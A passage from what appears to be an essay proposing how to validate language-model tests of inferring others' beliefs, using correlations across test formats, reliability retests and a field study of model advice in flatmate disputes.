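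Every model would take each test twice, the second time with different scenarios and reordered answer options, to measure reliability. The researchers should also run the group-chat tasks with and without a hint that the group has a norm, since a model's default behavior can hide what it can do.

The nine scores give 36 correlations. It would be good evidence of a distinct ability if the three tests of inferring beliefs correlated around .60 with one another, and each correlated only .30 with the reasoning test in its own format. If the multiple-choice tests correlated .80 with one another while the three belief tests hardly correlated, the scores would mostly reflect the format. If all nine correlated around .80, one general ability would explain most of the variation in scores. With 50 models, a correlation of .50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .26 to .68, which is wide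 but narrow enough to separate these cases. The researchers should also repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, because three Gemini models were enough to change *HEART*'s result.

Testing whether the scores predict conduct requires real people. Researchers could recruit volunteers who are in a minor dispute, such as flatmates arguing about the cleaning, and randomly assign each volunteer to get advice from one of 20 tested models. Two weeks later they would ask both flatmates how things stood. The other flatmate's answer is especially valuable because the volunteer might be pleased with a model just for agreeing with them. Even with 100 disputes per model, the study would have only 20 models to compare, so a correlation between test scores and outcomes would have to exceed about .44 to be distinguishable from chance. Recruiting more volunteers would make each model's result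 more precise, but it wouldn't lower that threshold.
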